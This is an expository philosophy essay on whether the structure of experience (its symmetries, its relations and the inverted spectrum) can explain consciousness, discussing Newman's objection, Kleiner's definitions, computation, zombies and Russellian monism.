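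They also cite experiments in which scientists rerouted signals from young ferrets' eyes into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex developed an orientation map like those normally found in visual cortex, and the ferrets responded to the signals as if they were seeing. This suggests that a brain area's location doesn't determine which sense it serves. The experiments are weaker evidence for the role of symmetry, because the rewiring changed the source of the input, its statistics and the resulting circuits all at once.

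### From organising perception to constituting experience

Oizumi and colleagues illustrate equivariance with a program that finds the edges in a picture of a cat. Shifting the picture and then finding its edges gives the same result as finding the edges and then shifting them. Engineers can build other symmetries into a network. *Beyond Euclid* describes layers that use one filter to detect a feature in every orientation. The agent in *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) has a group structure built into its internal states. Such systems can be more exactly equivariant than any brain, so if equivariance were enough for experience, an edge detector would be a better candidate for it than a mouse.

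Oizumi and colleagues reject that inference. Their account concerns the character of experience in creatures we already have reason to think are conscious. They do not claim that a system with the right symmetries is conscious or that consciousness requires them, and they take no position on whether the qualities of experience are intrinsic or relational. In Kleiner's terms, they use the structural method without adopting structuralism.

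Even this narrower account assumes that neural geometry mirrors the geometry of experience, and the brain has many neural geometries. Activity in the primary visual cortex depends closely on the tomato's position, while many neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond in much the same way wherever it is. The person sees both what it is and where it is. We can't tell from symmetry alone which of these neural states, or which combination, to compare with the experience. Oizumi and colleagues propose alternating between using reports of experience to choose candidate neural states and using findings about those states to refine the description of experience. This is a sensible way to look for a match, but a match found this way is weak evidence for the assumption that guided the search. The hallucination model is a better test in this respect, because its map from the eye to the cortex came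 from physiology and not from what people said they saw.

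## Whether a structure fixes which experience occurs

A structure that matched human vision in every detail researchers could check might still not determine what people see. The same experiences might fit it in two different arrangements, experiences of another kind might fit it just as well, and even a stone might have it. Each possibility threatens the thesis that an experience is nothing more than its structure, but not the use of structure as a method. Negro (2025) also opposes the thesis in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*.

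### Exchanging red and green

In 1689, John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one person's mind the same idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both people would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow and sort flowers equally well, so neither could discover the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* credits Locke with the first explicit version of this case, now known as the inverted spectrum. The name is slightly misleading, because only people's experiences of colour differ, while the spectrum of light and the colours of objects stay the same.

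As an argument against structuralism, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some rearrangement of human colour experiences, such as exchanging the reds with the greens, leaves every relation among them unchanged.
2. If so, two people's experiences could differ by exactly this rearrangement from birth.
3. These two people would share every relation but have different experiences when they looked at a tomato.
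4. So the relations do not determine which experience a person has.

Researchers can check the first premise, which is a claim about human vision. Turning the circle of hues by 45 degrees would replace red with orange. Red has a pure shade that looks neither yellowish nor bluish, while every orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, so others would notice the change in what a person said about mixtures. Half a turn avoids this problem because it exchanges red with green and blue with yellow, which all have pure shades. But the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person whose hues were half a turn out would judge the most vivid "blues" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellows".

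The psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three rearrangements that avoid the problem with light yellows. The first reverses the red-green axis. The second reverses the blue-yellow and black-white axes together, so light yellow changes places with dark blue. The third reverses all three axes.

Other asymmetries also count against these rearrangements. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this would expose a red-green reversal, but it rules out only the reversal of all three axes, because only that reversal maps the red-blue range onto the green-yellow range. The Munsell system, which arranges colours by how they look, provides a broader argument. It spaces red, yellow, green, blue and purple equally around a circle, so red and blue are two steps apart, with purple between them, while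 red to yellow, yellow to green, and green to blue are one step each.

| Axes reversed | Where the red-blue range (two steps) goes | Steps there |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green | Green-blue | 1 |
| Blue-yellow and black-white | Red-yellow | 1 |
| All three | Green-yellow | 1 |

All three reversals therefore change the spacing of hues. Hues are also asymmetric in other ways. Darkened yellow becomes brown, which looks like a different colour, while darkened blue still looks blue. A pale bluish red is pink, but a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one. Reds may also look warm and blues cool for reasons other than learned associations with fire and water.

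The colour circle's symmetry depends on which relations we include. The Natural Color System places each hue by its apparent proportions of red, green, blue and yellow. This puts the four pure hues a quarter-turn apart, and reversing an axis preserves all the distances between them. If we also count the shades that people can distinguish, the symmetry disappears. The colour-matching study by Kawakita and colleagues also suggests that the structure is asymmetric.

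### Creatures with more symmetric colours

Philosophers who defend the inversion argument have mostly responded by imagining perceivers whose colour experience is more symmetrical than ours. Sydney Shoemaker considers someone who sees only black, white and greys, then swaps each grey with its mirror image across the middle of the scale. Ned Block imagines people much like us but without the asymmetries, who would find a name for light green as natural as we find "pink" for light red. If such people are possible, then relations could fail to determine which experience occurs, even if they happen to determine it for us.

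David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that every possible quality space is asymmetrical. Structuralists need a claim this strong if they want to reject the argument's first premise, that symmetric colour spaces are possible. Their thesis is about what an experience is, so they can't defend it with facts about the human eye and brain alone. They could instead accept the premise and deny that swapping the colours in a symmetric space would change what a creature with such a space experiences.

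Asymmetry also leaves open the possibility of replacing all the qualities in a space with others, even though it prevents us from exchanging them with one another. Suppose a creature had a set of qualities that no human has ever experienced, related to one another exactly as our colours are. Its quality space would be isomorphic to ours, and the isomorphism would pair our red with one of its qualities even if neither space had any symmetry. The facts about brown and pink won't persuade someone who thinks this creature is possible that it isn't. A structuralist has to say that the description is confused, and that qualities related in all the same ways as our colours would be our colours.

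### What a symmetric structure leaves undefined

The inversion argument also limits what scientists can refer to. In *Qualitative Structure, Automorphism Groups and Private Language*, Kleiner starts from Austen Clark's remark that only structural properties "generalize across individuals". Stimuli, behaviour and reports can't identify a quality in the same way for everyone, since the same light might produce different qualities in different people, so a general theory can pick out a quality only by its structural properties. But an automorphism maps a quality to another with the same structural properties, so a structural description that fits one fits both. Kleiner concludes that only the part of the space that every automorphism leaves unchanged has a definite referent.

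Suppose the only relations among colours were equal spacing around the hue circle and distance from grey. Every rotation of the circle would preserve them. People could then share the relation described by "the colour opposite this one", and "grey" would have a definite referent because grey stays at the centre. "Red" would have no definite referent, since a rotation can move red to any other equally vivid hue. If the actual colour space has no symmetries, the name of every colour in it has a definite referent and the result does not undermine colour science. Kleiner also proposes using symmetry groups and their actions to let mathematical theories address the remaining, "private" part.

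### Six ways to permute three channels

The LessWrong post *inverting qualia with group theory* works through a fully symmetric case. It begins with Chalmers's version of the thought experiment, in which a person's physically identical twin has blue experiences wherever the person has red ones. The post represents a colour by three numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels, as a computer screen does. There are six ways to permute these channels: leave them unchanged, swap one of the three pairs, or rotate all three in either direction.

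The orbit of an item, meaning everything the permutations can turn it into, has one, two, three or six members.

| Item | Permutations that leave it unchanged | Size of orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, such as (5, 5, 5) | 6 | 1 |
| A direction of rotation: red to green to blue, or the reverse | 3 | 2 |
| A colour with two equal channels, such as (9, 2, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| A colour with three different channels, such as (9, 5, 2) | 1 | 6 |

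No single colour has an orbit of size two, because a colour that stays the same under rotation must have three equal channels, and then swaps don't change it either.

The person and the twin have to behave identically, so *inverting qualia with group theory* requires every mental operation to be equivariant, meaning that permuting the channels before or after the operation gives the same result. Capping every channel at 7 meets this condition. The post contrasts this with an operation that produces an image of the word "red", "green" or "blue" depending on which channel is strongest. That operation treats the channels differently, so it would reveal which twin was which.

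Less obviously, the two also cannot both perform the same rotation and still behave alike. Suppose the person sees (9, 5, 2) and the twin, whose red and blue are exchanged, sees (2, 5, 9). Someone asks them both to imagine giving grass the colour of blood, the sea the colour of grass, and blood the colour of the sea. The person moves red's value to green, green's to blue and blue's to red, and gets (2, 9, 5). What the twin calls "the colour of blood" is in the blue channel, so the twin moves blue's value to green, green's to red and red's to blue, and gets (5, 9, 2). This is still the person's result with red and blue exchanged, so they continue to behave alike, but they have rotated the channels in opposite directions. If the twin had performed the person's rotation, the result would have been (9, 2, 5), and they would no longer have behaved alike.

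The same limit applies to speech. Permuting someone's colour channels doesn't change a spoken word, so a rule that turned colours directly into words would have to give every colour in an orbit the same name. Pure red and pure blue are in the same orbit, but people call them by different names. They can do this by comparing a colour with a memory. When someone sees a tomato and remembers blood, the two colours match, and they still match if a permutation changes both. The word "red" can then depend on the match without depending on which quality the two colours share.

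### An empty difference or a missing property

This analysis describes what the person and the twin could do if the inversion were possible, but it doesn't show whether their experiences differ. According to the post, believers in intrinsic colour qualities can treat it as an account of which mental operations preserve the physical symmetry, while sceptics can treat it as a clue to the source of the illusion that such qualities exist. Sceptics see no reason to believe in a further difference once we have explained everything the twins do and say. The post describes inversion arguments as fairly weak, but says that a fuller case against them would have to explain how experiences relate to beliefs about those experiences.

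*Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia* defends the sceptical reading by comparing colours with points in space and time. In general relativity, shifting the contents and geometry of a region across the underlying points gives another solution to the equations. The two solutions have the same measurable distances and differ only in which point is where. Most people who discuss this example conclude that they describe the same world. The essay treats inverted colours in the same way and concludes that the hard problem of consciousness is not a real problem.

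The logical positivists had reached a similar conclusion about inversion because they held that a statement nobody could verify was meaningless. Some used the inverted spectrum as an example. The comparison with physics is a better argument because it doesn't rely on that theory of meaning. It shows that scientists sometimes have good reason to count two descriptions as one when they differ only by a symmetry.

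However, the comparison assumes that colour qualities are like points of spacetime. People claim to know what red is like, but not what a particular point is like apart from what happens there. Believers in intrinsic qualities count this claimed knowledge of red as the evidence that a structural description has left something out. On their reading, the six permutations show that structure fixes an experience only up to its orbit, and an intrinsic property determines which experience in that orbit occurs.

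This reading makes it difficult to explain how people know which quality they experience. When the person looks at a tomato and thinks "I know exactly what this is like", the twin has the same thought for the same physical reasons. The thought would have occurred whichever quality was present, so it is hard to see how it could be evidence of that one in particular. Someone who accepts the reading can answer that knowing a quality consists in having it, not in detecting it from a distance. The dispute therefore depends on what it takes to know one's own experience, and the mathematics of symmetry does not settle that.

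### Newman's proof

Newman's objection to Russell is more general because it doesn't require any symmetry. Suppose that, according to a theory, some relation gives a person's experiences a structure W. Newman pointed out that this claim is almost empty, because any collection with enough members can have any structure.

Let W have a set of elements D and a relation R, and let C be any collection with as many members as D. Since the numbers are equal, there is a one-to-one matching f that sends each element of D to a member of C. Now define a new relation on C:

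R_C = { (f(x), f(y)) : (x, y) is in R }

By this definition, f(x) bears R_C to f(y) exactly when x bears R to y. The matching is therefore an isomorphism, so C has the structure W. The same construction works for relations with more than two places, and for distances if we give each pair in C the distance between its partners in D.

Black, grey and white are ordered from dark to light. An itch, the smell of coffee and the sound of a bell can be given the same structure, because a relation in mathematics is just a set of ordered pairs, and the pairs (itch, coffee), (coffee, bell) and (itch, bell) order the sensations in the same way as the shades. Any three different sensations could be ordered like this, whatever they feel like.

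In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner argues that the problem undermines both versions of structuralism. If an experience is only structure, then it amounts to a number of items. If we can know only the structure of experience, then we can know only how many items there are.

In everyday research, scientists avoid the problem by naming the relation. Participants who rate colours understand the word "similar", so the scientists are studying felt similarity rather than an arbitrary set of pairs. But Kleiner points out that this depends on a shared language. We can't explain to a bat which of its relations we mean, and a language model may not use words as we do. A theory meant to apply to bats or language models has to identify the relation another way.

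Exchanging dark and light greys, as in Shoemaker's black-and-white case, preserves how different they look from each other but reverses their order, turning "darker than" into "lighter than". A structuralist could argue that the exchange is therefore not a symmetry. This argument works only if the description of the structure specifies which of the two relations is "darker than". If it specifies only that some relation orders the greys, the original and reversed scales fit it equally well.

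### Restricting which relations count

The natural response to Newman is to exclude relations like the one that ordered the itch, the coffee and the bell. Proposed solutions differ on the grounds for excluding them. Lyre relies on the spatial and temporal relations that the senses carry over into the nervous system, and follows Russell's own answer to Newman, that we are directly acquainted with some of these relations. Kleiner observes that this approach concerns what a perceiver can know about the world, while the problem for a science of consciousness is what its claims about experience mean.

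Chalmers adopts Carnap's solution and allows only natural relations, which excludes relations defined only by listing pairs. He concludes that "any construction system needs something extra-logical in the base". William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup go further and argue that Newman's problem shows consciousness must have intrinsic qualities. This doesn't follow, because a natural relation such as causation may be extra-logical without being an intrinsic quality.

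Kleiner objects to the appeal to naturalness for several reasons. Scientists change their minds about which kinds are natural, and picking out the natural ones may require non-structural language. The appeal also assumes that experiences already have mathematical relations in them. But Kleiner thinks that mathematics is a language for describing experience, and that nobody experiences colours as a metric space.

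### Kleiner and Ludwig's definition

Kleiner's own solution uses a definition that Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, introduced for other reasons. Earlier researchers had generally required two things of a structure: its elements had to correspond to aspects of experience, such as colour qualities, and its axioms had to hold. Kleiner and Ludwig found three faults with treating these conditions as sufficient:

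- They allow incompatible structures. One can divide the same set of colours into neighbourhoods so that every subset counts as one, or so that only two halves and their union do. Both satisfy the axioms for such a system (along with the empty set).
- They allow arbitrary redefinitions. If a set of distances meets the conditions, then so do the same distances multiplied by 2, or by any other positive number.
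- They are indifferent to consciousness. Choosing a set of colours and then defining neighbourhoods on it takes a few lines of mathematics and no attention to how the colours look.

These faults have the same source as Newman's objection. The elements have to match something in experience, but the relations don't.

Kleiner builds up the missing requirement in stages. The first stage requires every relation to have some counterpart in experience, such as the felt similarity of two reds, but the counterpart could have nothing to do with the relation. The second stage also requires both to connect the same number of items, so that a relation between two colours needs a counterpart that holds between two colours. This is still too weak, because "is darker than" could be paired with "is more vivid than", which also connects two colours.

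The final version uses changes in experience, which Kleiner and Ludwig call variations. If someone looks from a tomato to the sky, red gives way to blue. Such a change can preserve or break a mathematical relation. A structure belongs to experience only if each of its relations has a felt counterpart that disappears in exactly those changes that break the relation. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), the preprint of the paper, explains how this requirement removes the three faults. Incompatible structures no longer belong to experience in the same way, a redefined structure needs its own felt counterpart, and researchers have to examine the experience to find out whether there is one.

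The set of pairs that ordered the itch, the coffee and the bell now fails the test, unless those sensations feel ordered in that way. So a collection of sensations no longer has the structure just because it has enough members.

### Structures without symmetry

Kleiner's solution characterises a relation by its automorphisms, which appears to work poorly when the only automorphism is the identity. The order black, grey, white has only the identity, but so does the order grey, black, white. The automorphisms therefore can't distinguish the correct order from the wrong one.

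Kleiner suggests that better mathematics might remove the exception, but also offers a proof that the exception is harmless. According to the proof, a single relation with no symmetry can't correspond to anything in experience. If this were right, the order of the greys would not belong to the structure of experience, although people plainly see some greys as darker than others. It would also be hard to reconcile with Kleiner's earlier test, that structuralism about a domain is true only if the domain has no symmetry.

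One way to reconcile them is to combine relations, as Kleiner allows. Suppose colours A and B look equally light, B and C look equally vivid, and no other pairs match. We can swap A and B without changing which colours match in lightness, and swap B and C without changing which match in vividness. No rearrangement of the colours preserves both relations, so the combined structure has no symmetry even though each relation has one.

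The proof also seems to exclude less than Kleiner says. Under the paper's formal definition, a change preserves a relation for a given pair if it replaces that pair with another pair that stands in the relation. Changing black beside grey to grey beside white preserves "darker than" in this sense, even though it is not an automorphism of the whole scale. The proof assumes that no change preserves the relation in this way, but some changes among the greys do, and the felt relation remains in exactly those changes. So "darker than" can have a felt counterpart.

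This rescues the definition but makes it depend on the felt relation, because the mathematical relation is correct when it holds between exactly the items that feel related in a certain way. Kleiner's definition gives claims about structure real content, but that content comes from experience. Three sounds that increase in loudness could meet the same conditions as the three greys, since each order has a felt counterpart. The definition can therefore exclude a made-up order, but it doesn't settle whether the items in a genuine order are seen or heard.

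### Relations with a basis in causes

Integrated information theory allows only relations of cause and effect. Putting two neurons in a set doesn't make one affect the other, so the theory isn't vulnerable to Newman's proof on the physical side. Kleiner thinks the problem is on the side of experience. The theory gives a way to calculate a structure for a system, but no way to translate that structure into what the system experiences. Chalmers has called this gap the theory's "Rosetta Stone problem". If the theory claims only that the system's experiences have this structure under some relation or other, Newman's proof shows that the claim is true of any experiences, provided there are enough of them.

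Hendren and colleagues claim to have "a principled answer to Newman's objection". In their view, the objection applies to a purely relational account of colour because that account defines each colour only by its relations to the others. They think red's internal structure would provide a basis for its similarities to other colours.

This answer is most convincing for space, where the theory pairs relations that people can introspect with causal ones. For colour, Hendren and colleagues call the proposed internal structures, or "kernels", a placeholder. They also expect that two kernels could be aligned in more than one way, for instance by brightness or saturation instead of hue. They would use people's similarity ratings to decide which alignment is right. That is a reasonable way to do research, but researchers would initially need the ratings, as well as the causal structure, to identify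 which part of the structure was hue.

An internal structure also consists of relations among parts, so a critic could repeat the inversion argument one level down and ask whether two people might have the same kernel but different experiences. According to the theory, they couldn't, because the experience is the structure. This identity claim avoids Newman's objection, but that is no reason to think the claim is true.

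*Are observers reducible to structures?* (2023) denies such identities in general. It argues that the structure of a carbon atom, or of any particle, could exist in any parameter space, meaning any set of variables that might describe a world. If so, having an observer's structure would not be enough to be an observer. Like Newman's, this argument is strongest when the structure is described abstractly. Someone who requires particular causal relations can reply that rewriting a system in new variables doesn't create new causes.

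### Whether a stone computes

A version of Newman's problem also applies to the many theories that connect experience with computation. A computation is an abstract structure of states and steps, and a physical system realises it when the system's states go through corresponding steps. Philosophers including Hilary Putnam have argued that if any correspondence counts, ordinary objects realise every computation.

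The two units described earlier copy each other and alternate between "A on, B off" and "A off, B on". A stone warming in the sun passes through 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. If we let 20 and 22 stand for the first state and 21 and 23 for the second, the stone goes through the same sequence. As in Newman's proof, we made up the correspondence after we knew what it had to match. If going through the right computation were enough for experience, every warm stone would have an enormous number of experiences.

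Chalmers replies that an object realises a computation only if it matches what the computation would have done as well as what it did, and only if different parts of the computation correspond to different parts of the object. The copying pair has a rule for each of its four states. If both units were on, for example, they would stay on. The object must also have one part that stands for A and another that stands for B, and changing the part for B must change the part for A a step later. The stone has no such parts. *Heads or Tails* (2025) likewise assumes as background that one system implements another only if their causal behaviour is consistent. But it treats simulation as partly relative to an observer, so a system might simulate something for one person and not for another.

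Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has recently argued that such restrictions aren't enough to make a computer conscious. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026), which accepts his argument in full, summarises it in two claims. The first is that symbolic computation is a description, not a process in the machine itself, and depends on a "mapmaker" who decides which physical states stand for which symbols. The second is that only a conscious being can be a mapmaker, so consciousness has to come before computation and can't result from it.

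*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) says that Lerchner mainly targets the claim that artificial systems such as large language models could be conscious because of their computations. It also extends the argument to theories that already restrict which physical systems count as realising a computation. It argues that a restricted abstraction is still an abstraction, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to the class it defines.

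That last step is doubtful. It takes a person to classify shapes as triangles, but a shape has three sides whether or not anyone classifies it. Likewise, we may choose to ignore small voltage differences when we describe a circuit, but our choice doesn't affect whether one range of voltages reliably causes another.

Lerchner's argument is more persuasive about the symbols themselves. Suppose a component produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, it computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same component computes "or", because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Nothing in the component favours either labelling. But relabelling can't make it compute every function. If the inputs and output use the same labels, neither labelling makes it compute whether its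 inputs are equal.

The voltages have the same causes and effects whether the label is "and" or "or", so the choice of label makes no difference to a theory that ties experience to causes. A theory that ties experience to the symbols would have to explain which labelling determines the experience and why.

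## Whether structure can explain why there is any experience

A theory could describe what every brain state would be like if it were conscious, without explaining why any brain state is conscious. Lyre's theory of quality spaces has this gap because it relies on some further mechanism to make a state conscious. The question of why there is any experience at all is the core of the hard problem of consciousness.

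### Zombies and absent qualia

Philosophers often approach the question by imagining duplicates of a person that have no experience. The implications depend on how much the duplicate shares with the person. A functional duplicate has parts that play the same roles as the parts of the person's brain, though they might be silicon chips. If it lacked experience, it would be a case of absent qualia. A zombie is identical to the person molecule for molecule but has no experience. Supporters of Tononi's integrated information theory accept that absent qualia are possible but deny that zombies are. They think experience depends on the brain's internal causes and effects, which a computer could lack even if it did everything a brain does. An exact physical copy of the brain would have them all.

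Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, uses zombies to argue against materialism, the view that everything is physical. A zombie is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. Chalmers claims it is conceivable that all the truths of microphysics hold while some truth about experience, such as that somebody is seeing red, does not, meaning that even careful reflection reveals no contradiction in the idea. He argues that if this is conceivable, the world could have been that way, and that if the world could have had all of its physics and none of its experience, then experience is something more than physics. He thinks the laws of nature probably rule out zombies. A working brain may therefore be sufficient for experience by a law of nature, and the dispute is over whether the connection is stronger than that.

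Many materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. We can conceive that water is not H₂O, they point out, but water could not have been anything else. Experience and brain activity might likewise be one thing that we think about in two ways. Chalmers replies that someone who knew every physical fact, including how the liquid in rivers and lakes behaves, could deduce that water is H₂O. On the materialists' own account, nobody could deduce experience from the physical facts, so the identity would be a brute fact with no parallel elsewhere in science. This counts against the view but doesn't make it contradictory. Some materialists try to weaken the objection by arguing that our concepts of experience are unusual, for example because we apply them by recognition rather than description. Chalmers thinks they would also have to show why our intuitions about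 what is possible are unreliable in this particular case.

### The argument from structure and dynamics

People disagree about what they can conceive, so it would help to have a general reason for expecting a gap. Chalmers offers one, in which "dynamics" means the way structure changes over time:

1. The physics premise: physical descriptions characterise the world only in terms of structure and dynamics.
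2. The deduction premise: anything that one can deduce from structure and dynamics is itself just more structure and dynamics.
3. The experience premise: truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. The conclusion: nobody can deduce truths about experience from a physical description.

Chalmers supports the physics premise by pointing out that physics treats properties such as mass and charge as quantities that play a certain causal role. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new quantities and laws, but these were more structure and dynamics, and a future theory would probably add more of the same.

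The deduction premise allows for surprising deductions, such as deducing facts about living things from facts about particles. This is possible in principle because to be alive is, roughly, to do certain things, such as growing and reproducing, and a complete account of what the particles do would include those things. Chalmers calls this kind of link a "conceptual hook" and argues that the concept of experience doesn't provide one.

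The case for the experience premise relies on zombies and on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees a tomato, she seems to learn what red is like. A structuralist will object that colour experiences also have a structure, which Mary could have studied. Chalmers accepts this but considers it a different kind of structure. The similarity between red and orange is a similarity between two ways things look, and we can't tell from a bare pattern of distances that anything looks any way at all.

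Taken literally, the experience premise is too strong, because some truths about experience clearly concern relations, such as the truth that one pain is worse than another. *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited* (Mărăşoiu 2020) sets out a more careful version, which the philosopher Torin Alter defended in 2016. In this version, all physical truths are purely structural, but some truths about consciousness are not. The argument needs only one truth about consciousness that nobody could deduce from physical truths. The best candidate is probably the truth that there is any experience at all.

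Mărăşoiu also observes that the conclusion doesn't trouble materialists who compare experience to water, because they already accept that nobody can deduce experience from physics. It is a problem for those who expect a better science will one day let us make the deduction, and for structuralists who think the right structure makes experience logically inevitable.

### Three meanings of "structural"

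In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, Stoljar argues that no single reading of "structural" makes all the premises convincing. Stoljar wants to keep open a view, named after Thomas Nagel, that today's physics is incomplete and an ideal physics might describe properties that would explain experience. If the argument were sound, it would rule out this view, because even an ideal physics would supply only more structure.

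If, first, a structural truth is one about a relation, the physics premise may well be false, because physics may describe some properties that aren't relations. The deduction premise is false, because one can deduce the shape of a region from the distances between its points, and a shape is not a relation. Alter defends the argument by replying that truths about consciousness are not solely about relations. A comparison of two pains, for example, is also about pain. Stoljar answers that the same is true of physics, since the truth that the Earth is heavier than the Moon is also about the physical world.

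Derk Pereboom suggested a better definition, on which a structural truth is one that concerns no absolutely intrinsic property. An absolutely intrinsic property doesn't depend on relations among parts. The shape of a brain is intrinsic to the brain, but Pereboom calls it only comparatively intrinsic, since it depends on how the brain's parts are arranged. His definition therefore deals with the example of shape. But the experience premise now implies that feeling as if one is touching velvet, say, is absolutely intrinsic, and Stoljar thinks this is an open question. People can tell by introspection that they have this feeling, but not whether it consists of something else.

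Pereboom also argued that we can conceive of all the structural truths holding while nobody feels velvet. Stoljar replies that this is conceivable, in the demanding sense the argument requires, only if the feeling is absolutely intrinsic, so its conceivability can't be used to show that the feeling is absolutely intrinsic. The reply is fair, but it also applies to the original zombie argument, because if experience is structural, the idea of a zombie contains a contradiction that nobody has noticed yet.

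In later work, Chalmers defined structural truths by their vocabulary. Each theoretical term in a theory is replaced with "some property" and a description of what that property does, so "mass resists acceleration" becomes "some property resists acceleration". The result is called a Ramsey sentence. The only other words allowed are those of logic, mathematics, laws, causes, space and time. Stoljar objects to the words for space. Chalmers has also been sympathetic to the view that "square" refers to whatever normally causes experiences of squareness, and if that is what it means, a physical description that mentions square things already implies something about experience. If the spatial words were instead defined using only laws and mathematics, someone who knew every structural truth about the early Earth would know only that certain things had certain properties in lawful combinations,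 and couldn't tell that a volcano had erupted. This second problem is close to Newman's objection to Russell.

In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers responds that the fundamental gap is between structure and experience, and that the gap between physics and experience follows from it. Our everyday concept of mass may well include how heavy things feel. But we can define a new term, mass\*, for the property that plays the role of mass in the laws of physics, and do the same for space and time. Let P\* be the complete physical description in these new terms. P\* contains no hidden reference to experience, and "P\* and not Q" still seems free of contradiction. P\* also leaves out nothing physical, because mass and mass\* are the same property under two concepts, much as the mayor and the tallest resident can be the same person. In response to the volcano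 example, Chalmers notes that many philosophers of physics accept that physical descriptions are this abstract.

Mărăşoiu challenges the physics premise with ordinary objects. "A bowl of cherries is on the table" is a physical truth, but nobody could translate it into the language of particles and fields without losing something. If a failure of translation showed that experience is not physical, it would also show that cherries are not physical, a view Alter calls "cherry-bowl dualism". However, the argument is about deduction, which requires less than translation. Someone who knew the position of every particle, and what people mean by "bowl", could presumably deduce that there was a bowl on the table. The redness of the cherries might be harder to deduce, but that is part of the original problem of explaining experience.

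The physics premise matters a great deal to materialism, but much less to the question of whether structure can explain experience. If an ideal physics described something other than structure, and experience followed from it, materialism would be true, but the thesis that an experience is nothing more than structure would be false.

### An intrinsic filling for physics

Russellian monism applies the same approach to present-day physics. Its supporters start from Russell's point that physics leaves out the intrinsic nature of things, and suggest that this nature is experience or some simpler ingredient of it. On this view, when we imagine a zombie, we imagine something with the same structure as a person but a different intrinsic nature, or none. The view allows experience to affect what people do without any change to the laws of physics, because the intrinsic nature of things has the causal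 powers that the laws describe.

Chalmers finds the view promising but thinks it faces one serious difficulty, the combination problem. If every particle in a brain has its own experience, or whatever makes up experience, it is hard to see how billions of particles add up to one person looking at a tomato. Mendola (2025), in the *Introduction* to *The Neural Structure of Consciousness*, describes three parts of the problem that Philip Goff distinguished. Small subjects would have to combine into a large one. The structure of experience would have to match a person's psychology, even though the physical structure of the brain is far more detailed. Finally, a few kinds of particle would have to provide every colour, taste and smell, which Mendola considers the most damaging part.

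Russellian monists therefore assume that the simplest things have experience, or its ingredients, rather than deriving experience from structure. They may be right, but if the simplest things have experience, the view treats that as a basic fact and doesn't explain it. The version in which they have only simpler ingredients leaves room to explain experience, though nobody knows what those ingredients are.

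### Experience that only seems unstructured

Other philosophers accept that science describes only structure and argue that experience is structure too. Loorits (2019) argues in *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains* that the redness of red seems simple because we don't notice its parts. Building on work by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, Loorits proposes that each such quality is the structure of a vast network of unconscious associations. The redness of a tomato might consist of links to blood, ripe fruit, heat and many other things, none of which the person thinks of separately.

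This proposal has the advantage of making a prediction. Loorits describes a way for people to "peek inside" some of their own qualities, and expects that suitable brain-stimulation technology could let a person directly experience the structure of any of them. If that happened with red, it would be strong evidence that a quality can seem simple without being so. But it might not be enough to show that structure explains experience. A musician can learn to hear the separate notes in a chord that once sounded like a single thing, but each note still sounds like something. Similarly, a person who experienced the structure of red might find several smaller qualities.

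The proposal does less to explain why there is any experience. The associations are unconscious, and a brain must contain many networks of them that aren't contributing to any experience at a given moment. Loorits holds that each experience is identical to some process in the brain, which implies that nothing further is needed. But it is still unclear why this pattern of unconscious links is an experience when others are not.

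Mendola offers a related explanation based on what could happen as well as what does. A model submarine with a movable rudder resembles a real one more closely than a model with a frozen rudder, even if neither rudder ever moves, because it shares more of the real submarine's possibilities. Mendola calls such a pattern of possibilities and necessities "modal structure". When a person sees scarlet, part of what scarlet is like is its closeness to a pure red that may be nowhere in view. The brain activity that underlies seeing scarlet likewise occurs in a network that could have been active in other ways, and would then have produced experiences of other colours. Mendola argues that this network's modal structure explains the modal structure of the colours as they appear.

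Mendola recognises that this doesn't explain presence, since a machine might represent an insect just as our visual system does without being conscious. To explain presence, Mendola appeals to the whole nervous system of a living animal, whose cells take in energy and reproduce. This system connects what the animal senses with what it can do. Mendola holds that phenomenal consciousness is a modal structure linking sensation to action, and that it is identical to a structure of this kind in the nervous system.

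The match in detail supports the account of colour, but the evidence about presence is weaker. It consists largely of the observation that animals are the clearest cases of conscious beings, while stumps and rocks are not. A dualist, who believes that experience is additional to the physical world, can accept all of this and say that a law of nature connects the two structures. Mendola answers that such a law would be far more complicated than any other basic law, and would exist for the sake of a small part of the life on one planet. This reasonable objection to dualism gives us a reason to prefer an identity to a law, but it doesn't show why the identity holds.

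Supporters of integrated information theory also reject the experience premise, because they identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects. But they begin with experience and look for a physical structure to match. Someone who had only a table of a grid's causes and effects would need to be told of this identity before they could conclude that the grid had any experience. So the theory may explain why space feels extended to a creature that has experiences, but on the question of why there is any experience, it is in much the same position as the comparison with water.

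### No filling anywhere

Russellian monism gets much of its appeal from the thought that relations must hold between things that have a nature of their own. Ontic structural realists deny this. They think the physical world is only structure, and that particles are nothing more than their places in it. If they are right, physics does not leave out an intrinsic nature that experience could supply. Loorits draws on a version of this view developed by James Ladyman and colleagues, and concludes that conscious experiences are among the structures that exist objectively in the world.

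Extending structuralism from physics to the mind needs its own argument. Chalmers points out that removing everything but structure from the physical world makes dualism more plausible, if anything. When Galileo and Descartes decided that colours were not really in objects, they moved them into the mind. An ontic structural realist who leaves experience as it seems therefore widens the gap between the physical world and experience. Only one who extends the view to experience, as Loorits does, can answer the argument from structure and dynamics, by rejecting its premise that experience is more than structure and dynamics.

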